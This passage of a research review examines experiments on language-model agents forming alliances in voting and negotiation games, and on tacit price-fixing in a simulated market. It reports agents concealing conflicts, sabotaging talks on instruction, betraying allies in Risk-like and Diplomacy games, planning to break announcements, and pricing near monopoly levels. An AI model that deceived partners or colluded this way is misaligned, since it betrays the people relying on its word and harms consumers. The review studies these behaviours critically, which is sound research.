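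The difference in self-voting is firmer. In uniform groups of five, copies of Llama2 voted for themselves 87% of the time and copies of Qwen3 74%, while no model exceeded 44% in the mixed group of ten. Group size alone would only lower a random voter's rate from 20% to 10%. Copies may vote for themselves simply because they all write almost the same rule and have little reason to prefer another's, but Hota and Jokinen haven't yet tested whether the proposals differed. Each uniform-group figure also comes from only four games. Hota and Jokinen treat these figures as purely descriptive, because a group of identical copies lacks the variation between agents that a statistical test needs. Uniform groups of ten would separate the effect of group size from the effect of sharing a model.

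### Which rules won, and with what arguments

The mixed group produced a clear winner in 90 of its 120 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 won 21, Llama2 16, Phi4-Reasoning 13, Granite3.3 and Phi4-Mini-Reasoning 12 each, Phi4 8, Gemma2 4, Qwen3 2, and Gemma3 and Llama3 one each. If all ten models had been equally likely to win, a spread this uneven would occur about three times in ten million. The finding that some models were more likely to win is well supported because they all competed in the same rounds under the same rules, but DeepSeek-R1's lead over Llama2 and Phi4-Reasoning could be luck. Some models do write rules that other models prefer, but a proposal can be popular without an alliance.

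Every agent in a uniform group is the same model, so the average win rate per agent depends only on how often a round has a winner. With five agents, Gemma3's 19% means that about 95% of rounds had a winner. Llama2's 6% means that about 30% did, which fits its habit of voting for itself. Hota and Jokinen suggest that uniform groups help weaker models, as Gemma3 won only 1% of rounds in the mixed group, but win rates in the two kinds of group measure different things.

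Hota and Jokinen also sort the models into three types. They describe one type, "Competitive Soloists", as models that vote heavily for themselves and rarely win. They classify Gemma3 as a Competitive Soloist, though its self-vote rate of 3% was the lowest in the mixed group.

Llama3 and Gemma3 labelled the arguments by assigning one dominant theme to each proposed rule, the reasoning for it, and each explanation of a vote. People checked a tenth of the labels. Agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.61 for Gemma3's labels of the reasoning to 0.84 for Llama3's labels of the votes. Both models also played the game, so they labelled some of their own text.

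Fairness was the main theme in roughly 40–60% of the mixed group's texts, and legality in another 15–25%. In uniform groups, fairness was often the main theme in more than 70% of proposals. Solidarity and the common good stayed below 5% in the mixed group and nearly disappeared in uniform ones. Utility, the theme closest to costs and benefits, was also generally below 5% and peaked at 7% for proposals about the AI-composed symphony. Harm varied by dilemma, and was the main theme in 30–40% of the mixed group's reasoning about the car crash but in less than 10% of its reasoning about discrimination.

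Appeals to shared values, if these include fairness, were far more common than talk of costs and benefits. That may just be how models write about law, since the task was to draft a rule. None of the ten themes covers the argument that matters most to an alliance, "you voted for me, so I'll vote for you". Such an offer could have been counted under fairness if the agent also mentioned fairness. Hota and Jokinen did count how often agents named the agent they were voting for, though naming an agent doesn't show that the two traded votes. The rate ranged from 11% of votes for Qwen3 and Gemma3 to 54% for Phi4-Reasoning in the mixed group.

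They also claim that agents in the mixed group changed their arguments between proposing and voting, while those in uniform groups kept theirs. This claim is based on two rates, the share of rounds in which the theme stayed the same and the share in which it changed. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 138% for Llama3 in the mixed group and 59% for DeepSeek-R1 in uniform groups. The claim is best set aside until someone explains the discrepancy.

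### Negotiating with a greedy or hostile party

*NomicLaw* gives agents no interests beyond the points, so it is hard to tell who gained from a law. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) instead gave every party a secret score for every possible outcome. They adapted an exercise that teachers use to train human negotiators. In one version, a company wants to build a coastal sports complex and negotiates with the ministry that would fund it, an environmental group, a union, neighbouring cities and the local governor. The parties must settle five issues, such as the size of the grant and the location of the buildings, which allow 720 possible deals.

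Each agent knows its own scores, which add up to at most 100 for a deal, and the minimum it should accept. A deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry, reach their minimum. A coalition can therefore leave out only one party, unlike the minimal winning coalitions of majority voting. The agents take 24 turns, four each, and see the last six messages. The company then proposes the final deal.

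Abdelnabi and colleagues asked six agents to compromise in a negotiation with 720 possible deals. About 55 of these deals pass, so a random choice would succeed about 8% of the time. GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of games, and one that satisfied all six parties in 33%. For GPT-3.5 agents, the figures were 20% and 8%. In other games, the researchers told one or two agents to be greedy, or told one to sabotage the talks by isolating another party.

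| Agents in the game (all GPT-4) | Games that ended in a passing deal |
|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% |
| One greedy agent, which wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy company | 27% |
| Two greedy agents that benefit from the project | 65% |
| One saboteur, which chooses its own target | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

In one game, a greedy environmental agent asked for stronger protection of nature and offered in return to back the others' preferences on jobs, the grant and compensation. It combined this cost-benefit framing with an appeal to shared values, arguing that a better environment would improve residents' lives. In its private notes, it listed the three issues it offered to concede as ones it didn't care about, so it would have lost nothing by the trade.

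Sabotage worked better with an assigned target, especially when the saboteur wanted much the same things as the company and the ministry. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the result as a powerful coalition, and the target scored lower in the final deals. When the saboteur chose its own target, the other agents often stuck with the majority and ignored the saboteur's proposals. Because the prompt told the saboteur to isolate someone, the experiment shows that GPT-4 could follow this instruction without seeing the other parties' scores. It does not show that agents gang up on each other unprompted.

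### The same deals without a conversation

Two years later, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested whether the conversation was necessary. They gave the company's agent the game description and the opening deal, let it reason once without messages from other agents, and asked for a final proposal. With GPT-4o mini, this lone agent succeeded in 90% of games, compared with 80% for a full group of six. When it could revise its proposal over six rounds, it succeeded in 80%. Each group figure comes from ten games, so a ten-point difference is one game, and the lone agent seems to have done as well as the group. Qwen 2.5 32B also found a passing deal on its own.

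The lone agent could do this because the description reveals much of what the other parties want. An environmental group will want environmental protection, and cities that fear losing tourists will want compensation, so the company can guess a reasonable compromise. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 agents could identify 61% of the other parties' preferred options before anyone had spoken.

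García and colleagues also point out that the agents in the original game never vote. The software counts a party as accepting if the final deal meets that party's minimum score. The company's agent makes the final proposal, and the others can influence it only by persuading that agent.

These deals are therefore weak evidence of alliances. The company and the ministry may both do well simply because the experimenters gave them compatible scores. The software calculates their support for the deal, and neither has to promise the other anything. The success rate doesn't measure persuasion either, since an agent that hears no arguments does just as well.

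Messages may still have had an effect. In the games where a party other than the company was greedy, the company's agent had the usual instructions to compromise, so its final proposals could change only in response to what the others wrote. García and colleagues didn't run the saboteur games without conversation, because sabotage depends on it. But with 20 games per condition, the fall from 81% to 57% is about five games, which could be chance. In their own runs with conversation, deals in saboteur games were about as equal as deals among compromising agents, and they suspect the saboteur made little difference.

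They also recounted the acceptable deals in the base game after fixing an error in the original code, and found 77. In 62 of these, no party can do better unless another does worse. The agents' shared task is therefore mostly to find any acceptable deal, after which one party's gain is usually another's loss. This would be a good setting for studying alliances if the losing party could vote against the deal or offer someone a better one.

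### A coalition assigned in advance

A more realistic test compares simulated talks with an agreement that people reached. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the formation of the 2019 government of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region. The parties were the three that governed in reality, the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian-democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. The agents couldn't choose their partners or walk away to form another government, so the simulation can only show how assigned partners might divide up a programme, not who would ally with whom.

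Van Mulders and colleagues worried that ordinary language models are too agreeable to act as partisans, so they trained Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, separately on each party's manifesto. They first trained it to answer questions as the party would, then to prefer those answers to neutral or opposing ones. During the talks, each agent also received up to five relevant passages from its party's manifesto.

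An agent playing the *formateur*, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium, drafted the agreement. It ran on the N-VA version of the model but was instructed to act as a neutral broker. It also received a measure of how often each party's votes would decide whether a coalition wins. The agents negotiated 22 policy topics over four rounds, and the researchers repeated the simulation three times.

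Qwen3.6, another language model, then traced each provision of the final text back to the manifestos:

- 43.7% came from a party's manifesto and remained intact.
- 13.7% came from a manifesto but had become weaker.
- 13.7% combined proposals from different manifestos.
- 6.8% appeared in the opening statements but in no manifesto.
- 22.1% appeared only during the negotiation.

To estimate influence, Van Mulders and colleagues gave a party 3 points for an intact provision, 2 for a weakened one and 1 for a share in a combined one. N-VA got 40.0% of the points with 50.0% of the coalition's seats, CD&V got 31.8% with 27.1%, and Open Vld got 28.2% with 22.9%. The coalition needed all three parties for a majority in the 124-seat parliament, so they would have equal bargaining power if no other partners were available. Each party's share of the points in the simulation lies between one third and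 its share of the seats.

However, N-VA's lead is probably due in part to the training of the formateur, which drafted the text. In early tests, an untrained formateur favoured the moderate parties even when it had the figures on voting power. Replacing it with the N-VA version preserved the advantage that those figures gave the larger party. The score also counts every provision equally, whether it concerns the education budget or animal welfare.

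Qwen3.6 also compared each provision with the agreement the real parties signed in 2019. It found 9.9% fully present, 35.9% partly present and 54.2% absent. Of the provisions that came intact from a manifesto, 52.8% were at least partly present, compared with 24.7% of those that appeared only during the negotiation. The match rate was highest for education, at 75%, and among the lowest for finance and budget, at 28%. Many of the mismatches were invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education.

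These matches are weak evidence that the simulation reproduced the bargaining. The same three parties wrote the manifestos and the real agreement, so provisions copied at random from the manifestos would match some of it too. Van Mulders and colleagues don't report how many would. The natural comparison would be a single agent given all three manifestos, with no negotiation, as in the reproduction by García and colleagues. Gemma 3 was also released in 2025, so its training data may have included the 2019 agreement or news about it. No human experts checked Qwen3.6's labels, and Van Mulders and colleagues leave that for later work.

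### What votes and deals can show about alliances

Repeated support between two agents suggests an alliance only if it exceeds a baseline, which can be high. If A and B each independently vote for the eventual winner 90% of the time, they will vote for the same rule in at least 81% of the rounds that have a winner. A researcher could estimate the baseline by pairing A's votes in one game with B's votes in another game on the same dilemma. Agreement above that level would suggest that A is responding to B in particular, though A may just like the rules B writes.

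To rule that out, an experimenter has to make an agent choose between its partner and a better offer. In the warehouse example, C could offer A a division that saves A's firm more than the alliance does. If A stays with B and later gains from B's support, that is much better evidence of an alliance than a run of matching votes. The experimenter can also put C's name on B's proposals to see whether A's vote depends on the name or the text.

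A deal doesn't show how the parties reached it. The same deal can result from a secret arrangement, from compatible interests, or from one agent guessing what the others will accept. Researchers can help separate these explanations by removing the conversation, or by keeping it and changing the scores so that former partners want different things.

Neither *NomicLaw* nor the scored negotiation let two agents talk privately. Agents threatened by an alliance would have seen it forming and could have made counter-offers before the next vote or the final proposal.

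## Strategy games with private talks and promises that can be broken

In games of conquest, players can talk in private. A player usually starts too weak to win alone, so it needs a partner, or at least a neighbour that won't attack it. But only one player can win, so every ally eventually becomes a rival. Nothing enforces a deal, so a player that cares only about winning will break it once keeping it no longer helps. The software records every message and every move, which lets researchers compare what an agent promised with what it did.

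### Secret objectives in *Cooperate to Compete*

O'Neill and colleagues built a simplified version of the board game *Risk* for four players. The map has a region in each corner and two chokepoints between them. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins.

Four corners make only two diagonal pairs, so any two players want either the same two regions or completely different ones. Players with different targets can help each other until one is about to win, while those with the same targets are in direct conflict and each has a reason to hide it.

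In each turn, a player can attack its neighbours and start one private conversation of up to eight messages. It can also place up to two support troops on a rival's territory, but it can't put them on its own or save them for later. A promise of support is therefore easy to keep, although keeping it strengthens a rival. Players see only the territories they hold or border, and only the actions they take or that target them, so an agent may never find out whether an ally carried out a promised attack on someone else.

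In the prompt, O'Neill and colleagues call the agents' conversation tool "collude" and suggest using it to form alliances and propose deals. The games are therefore better evidence of how agents manage alliances than of whether they would form them unprompted.

Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three agents. Agents then played from the same 82 starting positions without people. The reference agents in the table are a random mix of six models, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest estimated strength of the six, played the same positions separately.

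| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
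| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

(One passage of the paper gives 83.5% rather than 73.5% for the share of people's negotiations that ended in a deal.)

People made simpler deals than the reference agents and bargained more aggressively. They received more than five promises of support for each one they gave, while the reference agents gave more than they received. People also more often attacked the rivals they negotiated with. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost two promises of support for each one it received and won about as often as people, so generous deals don't necessarily lose games. A weaker player may still gain by asking for more. When O'Neill and colleagues told reference agents to propose deals that favoured themselves, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9% in a larger set of 162 games.

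O'Neill and colleagues write in their abstract that people were significantly less reliable partners than agents. That is true of the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the five-point gap between people and the reference agents could easily be chance. Also, the people had only agents as partners, and people may feel less bound by a promise to software than by one to another person.

Agents that deceived their rivals more often did not always break more promises. GPT-5.2 read the negotiations and the agents' private notes, and judged that reference agents had deceived a rival in 20.2% of negotiations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31.2%. Yet Gemini kept more of its agreements. When O'Neill and colleagues told reference agents to use deception where necessary, their deception rate rose from 21.1% to 83.0% and their win rate rose to 32.7%. The share of agreements they kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%,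 so counting only broken promises would have missed most of the increase in deception.

In another test, the researchers told agents to pick one partner and return to it every turn "regardless of circumstances". These agents kept 77.0% of their agreements. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings with the same partner increase reliability, but the instruction comes close to demanding loyalty. These agents also won slightly fewer games, though the drop could be due to chance. Agents that could not negotiate did clearly worse, winning 12.3%. Conversation helps in this game, unlike in the scored negotiation about the sports complex.

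### One alliance from offer to betrayal

O'Neill and colleagues follow a 17-turn game in which Yellow and Blue wanted some of the same territory. In turn 3, Yellow hid this from Blue. It then allied with both Blue and Green, and in turn 6 it betrayed Green by persuading Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow as well. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, and by turn 14 it had restored the alliance and was benefiting from Blue's support. In turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

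Yellow's first deceit concealed a conflict of interest but didn't break a promise. Its response to Blue's betrayal was the opposite of permanent reversion, the strategy of never cooperating again after one betrayal. Yellow still needed Blue's troops, so punishing Blue would have hurt Yellow too. The final betrayal fits the theory better, since Blue had no later turn to retaliate. The researchers chose this single game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such alliances are.

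### Checking promises in Diplomacy

Players of the board game *Diplomacy* have long made alliances and betrayed them. Seven European powers compete, and the first to control 18 supply centres wins. Players negotiate, then write orders that take effect at the same time. A unit can normally push out a defender only with support from another unit, which may belong to another player. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that lets ordinary language models play the full-press version, in which players can send private and public messages. The model under test played France, usually against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model.

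After each round of talks, the models rated every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. As a power gained supply centres, it rated the others lower, and their ratings of it also fell, but less steeply. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception. One would expect this pattern if agents needed allies early and saw them as rivals later.

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues used two instances of GPT-4o as judges. Suppose France writes to Germany, "I'll support your army into Belgium." The first judge classifies this as a promise of support. If France made several promises, the one the judge is most confident about counts. The second judge then checks France's next orders and records a broken promise if France's army holds its position instead.

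Duffy and colleagues applied this method to eight games for each of four models. Defence covers promises to protect or not to attack, and neutrality covers promises to stay out of a conflict. Offence means joining an attack, and support means backing another power's units or positions.

| Promises broken | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
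| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Offence | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The models broke 60–78% of their promises of offence and support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little of them and break those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that models often leave their units idle, which keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack. Mistral-Small, for example, ordered its units to hold 59% of the time with the basic prompt.

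Some models may also have tried to help and failed. In the benchmark games, 6–14% of orders were invalid. The prompt lists the moves a model's units can make and the support they can give each other, but the model must work out how to support another power's units. Duffy and colleagues told the judge to count a failure to act as a broken promise, so a botched order can be counted the same way as a deliberate betrayal.

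The first judge's instructions also define promises broadly, including "We should…" and conditional offers such as "If you…, then I…". But the second judge's instructions don't mention checking whether the other power met the condition. In a test on 50 messages, judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All the judges in that test were GPT-4o at different settings, so they could also have made the same mistakes.

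Differences between models are somewhat more reliable, because all four had the same rules and judges. Kimi-K2 broke 51.2% of its promises on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2%. The share of promises that were offensive was almost twice as large for Kimi-K2 as for Gemini, but that explains little of the gap, since Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises.

Betrayal rates were higher against immediate neighbours, although Duffy and colleagues don't give figures. They point out that neighbours are natural early allies and later competitors. Neighbours are also easier to betray. For example, France can hardly break a promise of peace with Turkey when it has no units near Turkey.

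The judges would probably miss one of the clearest betrayals in the paper. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back two armies or face war. In return, it offered to move an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and promised "peace with a secure Italian boot". Italy complied. In spring 1908, France invaded, and it wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was in position to threaten Italy and could move on to Rome. The second judge checks only the orders that immediately follow a promise, but the invasion came three rounds of movement later. The diary doesn't show whether France already planned the attack in 1906.

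### Planned deceit and changes of mind

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when agents decide to break their word by asking for their plans before they made any announcement. In each round, five agents privately planned an action and an announcement, took turns announcing an action, and then chose what to do. They played ten rounds of six games, with 20 runs for each combination of game and model. Agents could always carry out the action they chose, so a broken announcement could not result from a failed attempt to keep it.

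In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to a diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 6/5 = 1.2 to its share of the bill, so every diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do. But each diner earns only 2 if all five order the expensive dish, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap one.

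Two other games have different incentives. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. In the weakest-link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so each agent does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. For uniform groups, the table gives the share of decisions that broke an announcement, split by whether they followed the private plan.

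| Planned / unplanned | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared restaurant bill | 96.6% / 0.1% | 26.2% / 0.5% | 98.2% / 0.2% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 1.3% / 27.9% | 27.5% / 34.4% | 57.2% / 8.5% |
| Weakest link | 11.6% / 3.7% | 0% / 0% | 18.8% / 6.2% |

Averaged over all six games and three models, agents broke 49% of their announcements, and about four-fifths of these breaches were planned. But behavior varied greatly between games. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 rarely planned to break its word. It may have heard others offer to volunteer and decided that it no longer needed to. In the weakest-link game, agents gain from knowing each other's real intentions, and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement.

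An agent can break its announcement without hurting anyone. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their announcements almost equally often, but GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one, while Llama did the reverse. The Llama agents earned 2.99 each on average, and the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00.

Honesty doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Claude agents went against every announcement they made in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6% in the second, but they still earned about 2 each. They had mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish and kept ordering the expensive one.

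Earnings could be much less equal in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treated announcements as commitments and Claude treated them as cheap talk. But two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents each earned 2.85 more than their rivals.

Like other private reasoning, the plans may not reveal what caused an action. The design may also encourage agents to follow their plans, because the software shows each agent its plan again before the announcement and before the final choice. The last prompt also asks for the agent's "ACTUAL" action and stresses that the choice is private.

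### When an agent ignores its announcement

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned the announcements instead of letting the agents choose them. They told each of nine models what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked what it would do. They used the same six games, played once in groups of three to five. On average, the models departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of cases.

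The baseline for that figure is how often a model would break its announcements if it ignored them completely. The researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often, and three of the games offer two actions while the other three offer six. Such a model would therefore break its announcement half the time in the first three games and five times out of six in the others, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was also 66.7%. The average model kept to its assigned announcement somewhat more often than this baseline.

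Shi and colleagues also asked who would gain from each departure if the others kept their word. Models helped themselves in 72.9% of the cases where they could do so without harming the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where doing so would harm it. They sacrificed their own payoff for the group in 27.7% of the cases where they could, and harmed or failed to help both themselves and the group in 19.3% of the cases where that was possible.

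GPT-5.1 then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, more than half of these explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. This result fits the baseline, but it is weak evidence about what the models considered, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. A model that picks the best action and ignores its announcement will break many promises without planning to deceive anyone, and a model that never made the promise has little reason to treat it as its own.

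### More reliable than people, but still unreliable

Agents in *Cooperate to Compete* kept their agreements at least as often as people did, while agents in the other studies broke about half of their promises. These findings are compatible because each study counts something different.

| Study | What counts as a promise | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | An agreement reached in private talks | Reference agents 30%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 22%, people 35% |
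| Duffy and colleagues | A commitment or offer in France's messages | 35–51%, depending on the model |
| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | An agent's own announcement of its next action | 49% on average, from 0% to 99% |
| Shi and colleagues, single games | An announcement assigned by the researchers | 57% |

Only O'Neill and colleagues had people play under the same rules. They found that agents were no worse than people in one game, though both could still be fairly unreliable. These studies don't show how many broken promises GPT-4o would count if it judged people's *Diplomacy* messages in the same way.

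The kind of promise also affects how often agents break it. In *Cooperate to Compete*, an agent can deliver support with one simple action, using troops it would otherwise waste. In *Diplomacy*, it has to write a valid order that fits another power's move, and it gives up the use of its own unit. If only promises of defence and neutrality count, the *Diplomacy* models broke roughly 13–36% of their promises, which is much closer to the rates in O'Neill's game.

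Even these rates don't show how much a promise changes an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent attacks a neighbour in 30% of turns when the two have no pact. If it makes a pact and still attacks in 30% of turns, it has kept its promise in 70% of turns, but the pact hasn't changed how often it attacks. To measure this effect, an experimenter could replay the same position with and without the conversation and compare the agent's moves.

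## Experiments in which agents cannot talk: tacit coordination on prices and low bids

When agents can't exchange messages, any coordination between them is tacit. Most of these experiments use the same artificial market, in which sellers set prices over many rounds and can observe each other but not communicate. A few use auctions or bidding games, where colluding means bidding low instead of pricing high.

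### The pricing game

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published a study of this market in 2020, using simpler learning programs, and many later researchers kept their numbers. Each unit costs its seller 1. Every customer buys one unit from one seller or buys nothing. If seller i charges pᵢ, its share of the customers is

e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^((2 − p)/0.25) over all the sellers' prices p).

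The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. A seller that cuts its price wins some customers from its rivals and some who would otherwise buy nothing. It doesn't win everyone, because the products differ and some customers prefer a more expensive one.

With two sellers, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is 1.92. The table applies the formula to a market with 100 customers.

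| A charges | B charges | A sells | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 47 | 22.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 37 | 33.7 |
| 1.80 | 1.80 | 41 | 32.7 |
| 1.61 | 1.80 | 60 | 36.4 |

If both sellers charge 1.80, A can gain most in a single round by cutting its price to 1.61, which earns it an extra 3.7. If B responds by charging 1.47 forever, A earns 10.5 less in every later round than if both had stayed at 1.80. The threat of this response can therefore sustain a price of 1.80 if the discount factor is at least 3.7/14.2, or about 0.26, so even fairly impatient sellers could collude in this market.

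### Two prompts, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profit, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a program. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority and never mentioned collusion.

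Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt. Both told the agents to explore many pricing strategies. One also told them not to take actions "which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Across 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the prompt about profitability, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum. When asked, the agents with this prompt consistently said that a lower price sells more, so the wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to rather than what they knew. The latest version of the study, from March 2026, reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

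The effect of a prompt also depends on how the model was trained. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to also weigh what would happen if everyone acted as it did. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, ordinary GPT-4o charged slightly more than the competitive price, the self-interested version matched it, and the moral version went well below it. Ordinary GPT-4o was also overly cooperative in simpler games, so a general tendency to cooperate may explain its high prices better than strategic calculation does.

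To find out what kept GPT-4's prices high, Fish and colleagues restarted their games from an early round, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erasing its insights. Across 3,024 such tests, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original game. Using a sentence about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both effects, because they went in opposite directions. The plans do influence prices, but each effect is less than a twentieth of a monopolist's mark-up over cost, so a single sentence explains little of the price level.

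Fish and colleagues also measured how agents responded to each other's prices. With the prompt about profitability, an agent charged about 1 cent more, on average, after a round in which its rival's price was 10 cents higher, and about 1 cent less after a 10-cent cut. With the other prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. But a 1-cent response to a 10-cent cut is a weak punishment, and an agent that drifts towards its rival's price would produce the same pattern.

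### Two patient agents, and three ways to measure their price

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ from each other. Their main agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. A game ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each condition ten times.

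Two patient agents met this condition after 195 rounds on average, at an average price of 1.801. There are several ways to express how high that is:

- The price is 0.331 above the competitive price of 1.47, a rise of about 22%.
- The monopoly price is 0.45 above the competitive price, so the agents achieved 0.331/0.45, or about 0.74, of the possible price increase.
- By the demand formula, they earned about nine-tenths of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

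The share of extra profit is larger than the share of the price increase because profit changes little near the monopoly price. The percentage rise is the easiest figure to understand, but it is the hardest to compare between markets because the competitive and monopoly prices both depend on the number of sellers.

The 195 rounds include the 100 rounds of similar prices that the rule requires, so the agents' prices typically converged in fewer than 100 rounds. The game stopped after those 100 rounds of similar prices, so these runs don't show how long the high price would have lasted.

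### Why three agents charged more than two

With three patient agents, the average price was 2.00. Keppo and colleagues report this as a rise of 36% because they measured every rise against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The figure looks odd, since collusion should be harder with more sellers. The table shows the results recalculated with the benchmarks that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

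| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported rise | Rise over the right benchmark | Share of possible price increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

The monopoly price rises with the number of sellers because customers with more products to choose from are less likely to buy nothing. Even at the monopoly price, two sellers would show a rise of only 31%, so some of the difference between two and three sellers comes from the market. The three agents also colluded more fully than the two, reaching exactly the monopoly price of 2.00. That may be partly luck, since 2.00 is a round number and so an obvious focal point. One agent praised 2.00 in its reasoning for matching its competitors'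 prices.

Collusion weakens with four and five sellers, but much less than the reported figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion did not emerge among five agents, and they report prices only 3% above the competitive level. The correct figure is about 15%, and the average price was probably higher, because that figure uses the lowest of the five prices in the last round. The five agents also never met the condition for ending the game, but that condition is harder to meet with more sellers, since one stray price breaks the required run of 100 rounds.

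### Impatient, poorly informed and unfamiliar rivals

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient agent with other sellers. One was a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error, keeping a table of how profitable each price has been after each pair of previous prices. They first trained it against a copy of itself, then either froze its table or let it keep learning.

| Pair | Average price | Rise |
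|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient agent with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient and impatient agents | 1.62 | 10% |
| Patient agent with a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58* | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent with a frozen Q-learning program | 1.51* | 2% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |

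(* These pairs never settled, so the figure is the average of the lower price in round 1,000.)

The results for impatient agents fit the theory only in part. Later punishment can't deter an agent that doesn't value the future, so a pair that includes one should end up at a price of 1.47. But the pair with one patient and one impatient agent settled at 1.62. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient agent's best reply was 1.55, but it lost only about 1% of its profit by charging 1.60. It may have stopped searching because there was so little left to gain, rather than because it was colluding.

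Keppo and colleagues write that mixing the two kinds of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely. Prices did keep moving, but when one of the algorithms was the program that kept learning, they ended about as high as in the pair where one agent couldn't see its rival's prices. Buyers would care more about how high prices were than about whether they had settled.

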